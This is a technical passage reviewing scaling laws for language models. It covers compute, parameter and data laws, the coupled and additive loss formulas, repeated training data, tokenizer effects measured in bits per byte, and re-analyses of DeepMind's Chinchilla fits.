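The most important later change to the loss curve itself was adding the constant missing from the 2020 formulas. Hoffmann's formula includes one, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise subtracts an irreducible loss before fitting a power law to compute. Researchers still use pure power laws over limited ranges. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits one to the best loss at each compute budget and finds that it holds approximately for ordinary language models. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same form between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, and cautions that the fitted law depends on the range and the training runs included.

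The way of counting parameters has also changed. The OpenAI team left out embeddings, which gave it a cleaner parameter trend but made its compute trend less reliable. Pearce and Song recommend including embeddings in both N and C, because omitting them biases the compute results for small models.

Some of the small models were also poorly trained. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated the OpenAI setup and then corrected its training settings one at a time. Better settings lowered the loss a lot at small scales but only slightly at large ones. The OpenAI compute line was therefore probably too steep before the batch-size correction, which may not have fully fixed the problem. With tuned settings, Porian and colleagues still found a slight curve in the loss, fairly consistent with a power law plus a constant.

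The advice to put most new compute into larger models has not held up. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.50, which leaves much more compute for data. If data also grows as C^0.50, the contradiction between the compute and data laws largely disappears, because the floor from the data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute law. Chinchilla's training, for example, used about 6,800 PF-days and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that budget, the 2020 compute law gives a loss of 1.71 nats, well above the data law's floor of 1.41.

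Kaplan and colleagues also combined the parameter and data laws into one formula, which raises the sum of the two terms to a single exponent. Hoffmann's formula dropped this outer exponent, but *Skaling* (2026) restores it while keeping Hoffmann's separate exponents for parameters and data.

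## Experiments that vary model size and data together

Each of the 2020 laws applies when only one resource is scarce, but most training runs are limited to some degree by both parameters (N) and data (D). Predicting the loss of these runs requires a formula that includes both N and D, and fitting that formula requires experiments that vary them together.

### The first joint form for transformers

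Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on subsets of WebText2, stopped each run when its test loss no longer fell, and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. With these values, the formula predicts the following losses in nats:

| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
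|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.79 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.75 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

With a billion tokens, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.16 nats and the second by only 0.04. With unlimited text, the same two increases lower it by 0.44 and 0.37 nats. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

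Three principles led to this formula. It has to allow for a new tokenizer, which should multiply the whole loss by a constant. It should reduce to the parameter law when data is unlimited and to the data law when the model is unlimited. The extra loss from a finite dataset should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large, as the variance of a sample does. This last principle is why the formula treats N and D differently, but Kaplan and colleagues had much less confidence in it. In a footnote they give a symmetric alternative, with separate exponents inside the brackets and a third one outside, which they rejected because it breaks the 1/D principle and needs an extra parameter.

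The formula also gives the cost of having too little text. Relative to the loss with unlimited data, the penalty is

L(N,D)/L(N,∞) − 1 ≈ [1 + (N/N_c)^0.74 × D_c/D]^0.103 − 1

The overfitting penalty depends on model size N and dataset size D only through the ratio N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much text to keep the penalty the same. Keeping it to about 2% takes roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. A billion-parameter model therefore needs 23 billion tokens, which is about the size of WebText2. These requirements may be too high, because the researchers didn't retune dropout, their main way of limiting overfitting, for each combination of sizes.

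Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the poor fit on the smallest subset might reflect a different regime, because overfitting set in very early there.

### Over 400 models at DeepMind

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million.

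Hoffmann and colleagues also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, whereas the OpenAI sweep used one schedule length for all models. The learning rate controls the size of each parameter update, and developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule could reach, because the learning rate hasn't come down yet. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with four schedule lengths covering a 16-fold range. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the model size within each.

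They then fitted the final losses with the three-term form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used inside their formula for much smaller networks:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed these estimates.

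For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (from unrounded terms)

For DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.03 nats relative to Chinchilla, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09. The two models used similar amounts of compute, and Chinchilla did have the lower loss on every subset of the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text.

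The formula fits runs below 10^21 operations less accurately than larger runs, and the fitting method largely discounted these smaller runs because it gives little weight to outliers. The best loss at each compute budget also followed a slightly curved line on log-log axes, so projections from the smallest third of the budgets differed from those from the largest third. Hoffmann and colleagues left this curvature for future work.

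### Deriving the compute law

The joint form implies a law for compute alone. For a fixed budget C, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. The two terms stay in a fixed ratio, so they shrink at the same rate as C grows. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and therefore

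L − E ∝ N^(−α) ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, this is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154. In the implied split, N grows as about C^0.46 and D as about C^0.54.

The loss changes very little near the best split of compute between parameters and data. With the rounded coefficients, the best model for Chinchilla's compute would have had about 32 billion parameters and been trained on 3 trillion tokens. That model is less than half Chinchilla's size, but its predicted loss is only 0.007 nats lower. A sweep can therefore measure the compute curve quite accurately even if it estimates the best model size poorly.

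### Whether size and data interact

The additive formula predicts that the same increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. With the published coefficients, going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, whether the model has 70 million parameters or 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues based this assumption on optimization theory, in which the speed of convergence generally doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

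Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested the additive formula, in which loss is the sum of a constant E, a term that depends on parameters N and a term that depends on data D. They used about 1,000 models trained at the AI company StepFun, increasing N and D by a factor of √2 at a time, and measured how much the loss at each model size fell from one data size to the next. E and the parameter term cancel in this difference, so under the additive formula it should depend only on D, but it also depended systematically on N.

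Their replacement, Farseer, keeps a power law in D but lets its coefficient and exponent change with model size:

L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N) × D^(−A(N))

Each of the three functions has three fitted parameters. Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to smaller runs and used it to predict the losses of six others, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula.

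*Skaling* reports a more direct test on 404 of the StepFun results. In any additive formula, the benefit of extra parameters is the same at every data size, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. The Meta researchers estimated this derivative from neighbouring runs without assuming a formula. It was nonzero across the grid and mostly negative. A negative value means extra parameters help more when there is more data.

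Their formula needs only one more parameter than the additive one:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Apart from the constant, this is the symmetric form in the OpenAI footnote. It reduces to the additive formula when k = 1. When k is below 1, more data makes the loss more sensitive to the parameter term, which gives the observed interaction. Adding a product term such as G/(N^μ × D^ν) to the additive formula doesn't work, because G would have to be negative to match the interaction, and the formula could then predict that large models trained on little data get worse as they grow.

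On the StepFun runs, the coupled formula reduced the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% for models larger than those in the fit, and from 1.98% to 0.88% for longer training. When model size and training length were both far outside the fitted range, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, but on Meta's own grid the corresponding error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. Farseer did worse than the coupled formula in most of these comparisons. Its nine parameters may be hard to fit. The Meta researchers got similar results with Farseer's own fitting procedure.

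A separate group, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), has since tested the coupled formula in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best loss. They then fitted both the coupled and additive formulas without the largest model. The coupled formula predicted that model's losses with a typical error of 0.0056 nats, compared with 0.0174 for the additive one.

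The coupled fits also change the estimated irreducible loss. The text, tokenizers and units differ between these datasets, so the values of E are comparable only within a row:

| Training runs | Fitted k | E, additive formula | E, coupled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Meta | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.85 |

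An irreducible loss of almost zero for the StepFun text is implausible, and *Skaling* doesn't interpret it literally. A smaller k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, and the fit can compensate by lowering E. A small k with a low E predicts similar losses to a larger k with a higher E until the loss is close to its floor, and none of these runs got that close.

The coupled fit also changes the compute exponent. Ajroldi and colleagues derive L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084) from it, whereas the additive coefficients for the same runs imply an exponent of about 0.13. In the coupled version, loss declines more slowly towards a lower floor. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 therefore partly reflects the additive formula, as well as the DeepMind data.

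The evidence for some interaction is strong, because it appears in three sets of runs and in derivatives estimated without assuming a formula. The size of the interaction is less certain. It is much weaker in the DeepMind runs, where the coupled formula predicted the loss of larger models no better than the additive one did. Training settings may explain some of the difference, since poorly chosen learning rates can hide or exaggerate an interaction. The three newer grids all used settings tuned to model size and data.

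### Repeated text

All these formulas except the 2020 one assume that a model sees each token only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the additive formula to runs that repeat their data. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes over the data. In their formula, D becomes an effective amount of data:

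D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs. Parameters beyond the number that suits the dataset are discounted in a similar way.

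Repeating data for a few epochs is only slightly worse than using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. It became a common rule of thumb that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data.

A discount can reduce the value of repeated tokens to zero but not below it, so it can't account for repetition that makes a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs that repeated their data many times, such as those with 44 epochs, and noted that their formula underestimated the loss in these cases. They expected better regularization, meaning stronger limits on how closely a model can fit its data, to prevent the rise.

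Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

where D includes repeats and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with repetition and with the number of parameters per unique token. This formula fits the 2023 runs better than the discount does. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the configurations that different formulas recommended for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, a more flexible version of their formula called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while the discount called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3, a difference of about 0.09 nats.

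Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, then looked up how much fresh text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

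2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

which is 5 or 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between 10 and 11 at 300. In the runs where they could check, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, which no discount can reproduce. With a penalty similar to that of Lovelace and colleagues, the formula fitted their runs with an error of 3%, compared with 13% for a discount.

These results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but it hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of linear regression with supporting language-model experiments, also concludes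 that the number of harmless epochs depends on the size and distribution of the data. The rule of four epochs is therefore a reasonable guide only for some runs.

Regularization also has a large effect. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, weight decay at ten times its standard strength reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay was 30 times standard practice. With tuned regularization, the loss on a fixed dataset kept falling as a power law in the number of parameters. This supports the 2023 expectation that the upturn comes largely from how the models were trained.

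Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, combine several of these corrections. Their formula has separate terms for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting, and counts unique and total tokens separately. It also caps the loss at that of a uniform guess, whereas the additive formula's loss goes to infinity as the data approaches zero. The cap makes parameters and training interact in the same direction that *Skaling* found. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine datasets, including five published grids of language models, and theirs had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs.

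### What a grid of runs can identify

The reliability of the coefficients in a joint form depends on how widely the ratio of tokens to parameters varies across the runs used to fit them. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter and both exponents are 0.3. The parameter and data terms then shrink in proportion, so the runs can determine only their sum. A = 400 with B = 400 predicts the same losses as A = 481 with B = 200, but at 200 tokens per parameter the two predictions of reducible loss differ by about 8%.

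Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that the problem remains when the exponents are merely close, as they usually are for language models. They derived a test of whether a planned grid has enough different ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed, including the DeepMind sweep, whose ratios ran from 0.04 to 341. Most of the others missed the target by less than a factor of four. Their fits may still be useful, but they determine the separate contributions of parameters and data poorly. An interaction term makes the problem worse because it adds another quantity to estimate.

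The StepFun runs form a large grid, but they leave open how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. Li and colleagues conclude that the ratio rises, while *Skaling* concludes from the same runs that it falls, both with its formula and with estimates that assume no formula. Barkeshli and colleagues also use such non-parametric fits, which keep the choice of equation from determining the answer but can't extend far beyond the runs.

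Forecasts at a fixed ratio depend much less on the joint form. For each of 14 ratios in the StepFun data, the Meta researchers held out the eight runs that used the most compute and fitted a power law in compute, with a constant, to the rest. The average error on the held-out runs was 0.99%, compared with 0.60% for a single coupled formula covering all ratios and 2.34% for the additive formula. A lab that keeps its ratio fixed can extrapolate with a simple compute law, but it cannot use that fit to predict how the loss would change at another ratio.

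## How tokenization and vocabulary size change the measured loss

Joint scaling laws count data (D) in tokens, and most measure loss (L) per token. Changing the tokenizer therefore changes both D and L for the same text, even if the model predicts that text equally well.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so it splits a text into fewer of them. Each token is harder to predict because it covers more text and there are more possible tokens to choose from.

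Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 1,700 nats, or 1.7 nats per token. A coarser tokenizer might split the same passage into 800 tokens. A model that predicted the passage equally well would still have a total loss of 1,700 nats, but its loss per token would be 2.1 nats, and its per-token perplexity would be 8.4 instead of 5.5.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids the problem:

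bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats) / ln 2

Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Kaplan and colleagues give an average of 4.3 characters per token for their training text, so the loss of 1.7 nats per token at which their compute and data laws cross is 1.7 / (0.693 × 4.3), or about 0.57 bits per character. The figure in bits per byte is about the same, because a byte of English text usually holds one character.

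Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, compared five tokenizers at Meta. One uses single characters. Another is the BPE tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which they also tested with most of its vocabulary disabled. The last, SuperBPE, allows tokens that span several words. The table gives the best result for each with 2 × 10^21 operations of training compute, with the loss per token and perplexity calculated from their bits per byte:

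| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 0.903 |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 3.71 | 2.18 | 8.8 | 0.847 |
| BPE, 75% disabled | 4.16 | 2.44 | 11.5 | 0.847 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 2.69 | 14.7 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 3.66 | 39 | 0.858 |

The character model has by far the lowest loss per token but the worst bits per byte. SuperBPE's perplexity is more than twice that of ordinary BPE, although its bits per byte are only about 1% higher.

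### What a new tokenizer does to a fitted law

A modest change of tokenizer can change the constants in the scaling laws by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a new tokenizer makes tokens 25% longer, and every model predicts text as well as before. The loss per token rises by 25% at every model size. In the 2020 parameter law, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, the constant N_c therefore grows by a factor of 1.25^(1/0.076), or about 19. In the data law, D_c grows by a factor of 1.25^(1/0.095 − 1), or about 8, because the same text also contains fewer tokens.

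The constants in Hoffmann's joint form are less sensitive. E and A would rise by 25%, and B by about 17%.

A change of units alone would not change any of the exponents, because it only shifts a straight line on log-log axes. But changing the tokenizer also changes the size of the embedding table, the compute spent on each byte of text and the amount of text that fits in the context. Experiments are needed to determine whether the exponents stay the same under these changes.

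### Exponents for bytes and subwords

The most extreme change is to drop the tokenizer and train on raw bytes, with a vocabulary of about 256. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte models and subword models (the usual kind, with a BPE vocabulary) of nearly the same design. They measured loss in bits per byte and fitted each family separately:

L = E + A/M^α + B/V^β

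Here V is the number of bytes of training text, and M is the training compute per token, which stands in for model size. The fitted exponents are α = 0.42 and β = 0.51 for bytes, and α = 0.46 and β = 0.49 for subwords. These values imply that the reducible loss falls at practically the same rate for both, in proportion to compute to the power −0.23 for bytes and −0.24 for subwords.

Changes to the training recipe moved the exponents more than the tokenizer did. Wang and colleagues tested two changes, separately and together. One has the model read and predict tokens in groups of four for the first 30% of training, so it trains on 1.9 times as much text in the same number of steps. The other adds embeddings for short sequences of bytes or tokens. α ranged from 0.34 to 0.49 across the four subword recipes, but the implied compute exponent stayed between 0.21 and 0.24 across all eight recipes.

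The fitted E ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 bits per byte, although all eight fits used the same test text. Wang and colleagues note that a reversible tokenizer leaves the total entropy of a text unchanged. These estimates therefore can't all equal the text's entropy, and the differences must come from the models or the fits.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also found similar compute exponents for two kinds of model. They trained 320 subword models and 988 Byte Latent Transformers (BLTs), which read bytes and group them into longer units inside the network. Experimenters can set the average length of these units without changing the vocabulary, and this study used averages from 1 to 12 bytes. The compute exponent was 0.206 for the BLTs and 0.181 for the subword models. The 95% confidence interval for the subword exponent, 0.135 to 0.226, includes the BLT value.

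Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found less similar exponents in *Breaking the Token Ceiling*. They kept the layers at 1.28 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion bytes, so compute grew only through more data. When the fit included a constant, the exponent was 0.50 for tokens and 0.37 for bytes, and the constants were 0.957 and 0.897 bits per byte, respectively. A change in the fitted constant can partly offset a change in the exponent, so this is weak evidence that the exponents really differ.

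Pure power laws exaggerate the effect of the tokenizer. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the compute that byte and subword models need to reach 1.0 and 0.8 bits per byte. Between those two points, the apparent exponent is 0.09 for bytes and 0.06 for subwords. Byte models have more reducible loss left at the same compute, which alone would raise their apparent exponent.

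### Counting data in bytes

The best ratio of training text to parameters also varies less across tokenizers when text is measured in bytes rather than tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, loss was lowest at about 60 bytes of English text per non-embedding parameter, regardless of token length. That is 60 tokens per parameter for a byte model but only 10 for a model with six-byte tokens, so a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter holds only for some tokenizers.

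Wang and colleagues' results support the finding that the best ratio in bytes depends little on the tokenizer. Without the two training aids, their fitted coefficients imply 52 bytes per parameter for byte models and 42 for subword models at 10^19 operations, and 38 and 39 at 10^20. In another comparison, their byte models did best with about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as their subword models, but only the byte models had the aids.

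### Byte models at equal size and equal compute

A byte model makes four or five predictions for every one that a subword model makes on the same text. It therefore uses several times as much compute as a subword model of the same size, and has to be smaller or train on less text to match the subword model's compute. The result of a comparison depends heavily on whether the experimenter holds size or compute equal.

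At equal compute, subword models have reached a lower loss than byte models over most of the range tested so far. Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained standard transformers with 48 million to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, using up to 2 × 10^21 operations. The byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as the subword models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. When they plotted the loss against the amount of raw text instead of compute, the two curves almost coincided. The byte models' disadvantage therefore comes mainly from the extra compute they use on each byte.

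Lee and colleagues predict that the two kinds of model will reach parity at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. This prediction is uncertain because the byte models' compute figure for 0.8 bits per byte is already slightly beyond the largest training budget, and the published numbers match straight lines on log-log axes, which include no irreducible loss. Those lines meet at about 0.69 bits per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate an irreducible loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on their own test text, so omitting this term could matter a great deal at that level.

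The compute penalty for using bytes was much larger for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of predicting them from left to right. To reach a loss of 1.2 bits per byte, the byte versions needed 34 times as much compute as the subword versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a single byte carries little meaning when its neighbours are hidden.

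The character models in the Meta experiments also narrowed the gap with BPE, from a loss 19% higher at 10^19 operations to one 6% higher at 2 × 10^21. Part of the initial gap came from the compute needed for the output layer, because the character vocabulary had 148,000 entries to cover many scripts. In the smallest character model, the vocabulary layers used about two-thirds of the compute. BLTs with one-byte units avoided this extra compute, and their disadvantage compared with four-byte units also shrank, from 7% to 3%.

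At a fixed model size, byte models can reach a lower loss than token models if they are trained with enough compute. Marathe and colleagues' formulas put the crossover at about 10^21 operations, within the range of the experiments. At that point the token model has trained on almost five times as much text and is approaching its minimum loss. The byte model's minimum is lower, probably because it uses nearly five times as much compute on the same text.

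Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by running text through a subword model's layers four times, which adds compute but no parameters. This closed most of the gap to byte models of the same size. Byte models did better in their main equal-size comparison partly because only those models had the training aids. Without the aids, the fitted formula gives a best loss of 1.12 bits per byte for byte models and 1.13 for subword models at a network width of 1,024 (a little over 200 million parameters). With both aids, the losses are 1.07 and 1.10.

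### The best vocabulary size

Most tokenizers lie between single bytes and very long tokens, and their developers have to choose a vocabulary size. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, treated this choice as another scaling variable. They trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters and vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 entries. They counted training data in characters and used a normalised loss:

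L_u = −(1/T) × Σ log [p(token i | all earlier tokens) / p(token i)]

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token i) is the token's overall frequency. The result is the ordinary loss minus the loss of a model that uses only these frequencies and no context. Tao and colleagues found that this difference correlates strongly with bits per character.

A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, but with diminishing returns. "Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" gives a formula for BPE in which increasing the vocabulary from 4,000 to 32,000 entries raises the average token length from 3.0 to 3.9 characters, while tripling it to 96,000 raises the average only to 4.3. The output layer keeps growing with the vocabulary, and the rarest tokens appear too seldom in the training data for the model to learn them well.

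Tao and colleagues added a term for vocabulary parameters to Hoffmann's formula. The new term's exponent was 0.67, compared with 0.45 for both the other parameters and the data, so a shortage of vocabulary parameters matters less as models grow. They concluded that vocabulary parameters should grow as C^0.42 and other parameters as C^0.50, where C is training compute. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, they predicted that the best size would be at least 216,000.

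That prediction extrapolates to a model about 60 times larger than any in the fit. Tao and colleagues tested their method on a model with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, but they compared benchmark scores instead of loss. With compute divided evenly between model size and data, using the predicted vocabulary of 35,000 entries instead of 32,000 raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 48.5%. The gain is small given standard errors of 0.5 to 2.1 points on the individual tests.

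Limisiewicz and colleagues found instead that the best token length falls as compute grows. For BLTs, it fell from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. The two studies varied different things. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, a larger vocabulary made tokens longer but also increased the computation needed for the output layer. That extra computation matters most for small models and less as they grow, which favours larger vocabularies at scale. Limisiewicz and colleagues kept the computation due to the vocabulary almost constant, so they measured the effect of token length more directly.

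The study's evidence is stronger for BLTs than for ordinary subword models. At the largest budget, disabling 90% of the BPE vocabulary lowered the loss by only 0.15%. The fitted formula gives a best subword length of about 2.8 bytes for that budget, but the study tested no subword tokenizer between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes.

### Separate input and output vocabularies

A model uses its vocabulary both to read text and to predict it. Reading a token only requires looking up its embedding, but predicting one requires a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Huang, Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance tested the two uses separately in *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025). They trained small models on an artificial language with three symbols. Grouping the input symbols in threes helped models of every size. Grouping the output symbols the same way helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one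 with 2.4 million.

For real text, they kept the output vocabulary unchanged and added input embeddings for sequences of recent tokens. The models still predict the same tokens, so their losses per token are directly comparable with those of ordinary models. In a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, adding embeddings for pairs of tokens gave

L = 2.6754 − 0.0256 × log10(m)

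where m is the input vocabulary size, which went up to about 12.8 million. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.026 nats. Like Banko and Brill's accuracy curves, this trend is logarithmic and not a power law.

Using triples as well as pairs lowered the same model's loss by 0.08 nats in total. In an ordinary model with a billion parameters, the reduction grew from 0.12 nats after 400 billion tokens to 0.14 after a trillion. The larger input vocabulary added about 13 billion embedding parameters to the mixture-of-experts model but less than 0.5% to its compute per token, so where the model falls on a plot of loss against N depends almost entirely on whether N includes embeddings.

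### Differences that remain in bits per byte

Bits per byte allow a fair comparison between tokenizers only if the rest of the test is the same. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and some carry less information per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect of information per byte by padding English text with dummy bytes to double its length. The best loss fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte, although the text contained no less information. Scripts that need several bytes per character have a similar effect. Even for English, the losses in these studies aren't directly comparable, because the Meta tokenizer study tested its models on web pages, while Wang and colleagues used a mixture that also included books, scientific papers and code.

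Context length affects the measured loss because the first bytes of a passage are harder to predict than later ones. If two models get the same number of tokens as context, the one with longer tokens sees more text, which lowers its bits per byte. Tao and colleagues matched contexts in tokens, while Limisiewicz and colleagues gave every model 8,192 bytes and suggest that this difference could partly explain why the two studies disagree about large vocabularies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the subword models had a context of about 9,300 bytes and the byte models 8,192, which gave the subword models a small advantage.

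Subword models can also produce the same text from different token sequences, for example as one long token or two short ones. The usual calculation counts only the probability of the sequence the tokenizer produces, so it slightly overstates the models' loss on the text.

Document boundaries can also affect the result, because many models predict a marker at the end of each document that adds to the total loss but not to the byte count. If the loss on the marker is 5 nats in a 1,000-byte document, counting it adds about 0.007 bits per byte. That is more than five times the difference between the full BPE vocabulary and the one with 90% of its entries disabled.

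## Re-analyses of published fits

Two researchers can fit the same formula to the same set of training runs and get different coefficients if they exclude different runs, weigh the errors differently or start the search for the best fit from different values. Re-analyses test the effect of these choices, usually using published results and training few or no new models. They can show whether a published number follows from the data, but most can't show whether the original models were well trained.

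### Refitting the DeepMind sweep

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered data on 245 DeepMind training runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The plot's file stored each point's position, which gave model size and compute, and its colour, which gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats.

They then fitted the same joint form by the same method, which compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. It minimizes the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs don't dominate the fit. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The result was

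L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error is 0.03 for the irreducible loss E and 0.02 for each exponent. The data coefficient, estimated at 2,085.43, has a standard error of 1,293 because a small change in the data exponent can offset a large change in this coefficient.

The choice of coefficients changes the predicted loss of a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, as follows:

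| Coefficients | E | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Refitted with the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.01 |

The published and refitted estimates of total loss differ by only 2%, but the refitted estimate of reducible loss is more than a third lower. Nearly all of that reduction is in the data term. The difference matters more for larger models. With a little under 50 times Chinchilla's compute, the original unrounded formula predicts a loss of 1.82, which equals the irreducible loss in the refitted formula.

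The refit also removes an inconsistency in the DeepMind paper. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways, and only the third used the joint form. The first two supported the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla, while the third implied about 70. With the refitted coefficients, the best model for Chinchilla's compute has about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice on splitting compute still holds when the analysis is changed in various ways.

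Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems with the original coefficients, the first of which was rounding. The original paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Rounding raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens and explains most of the poor fit.

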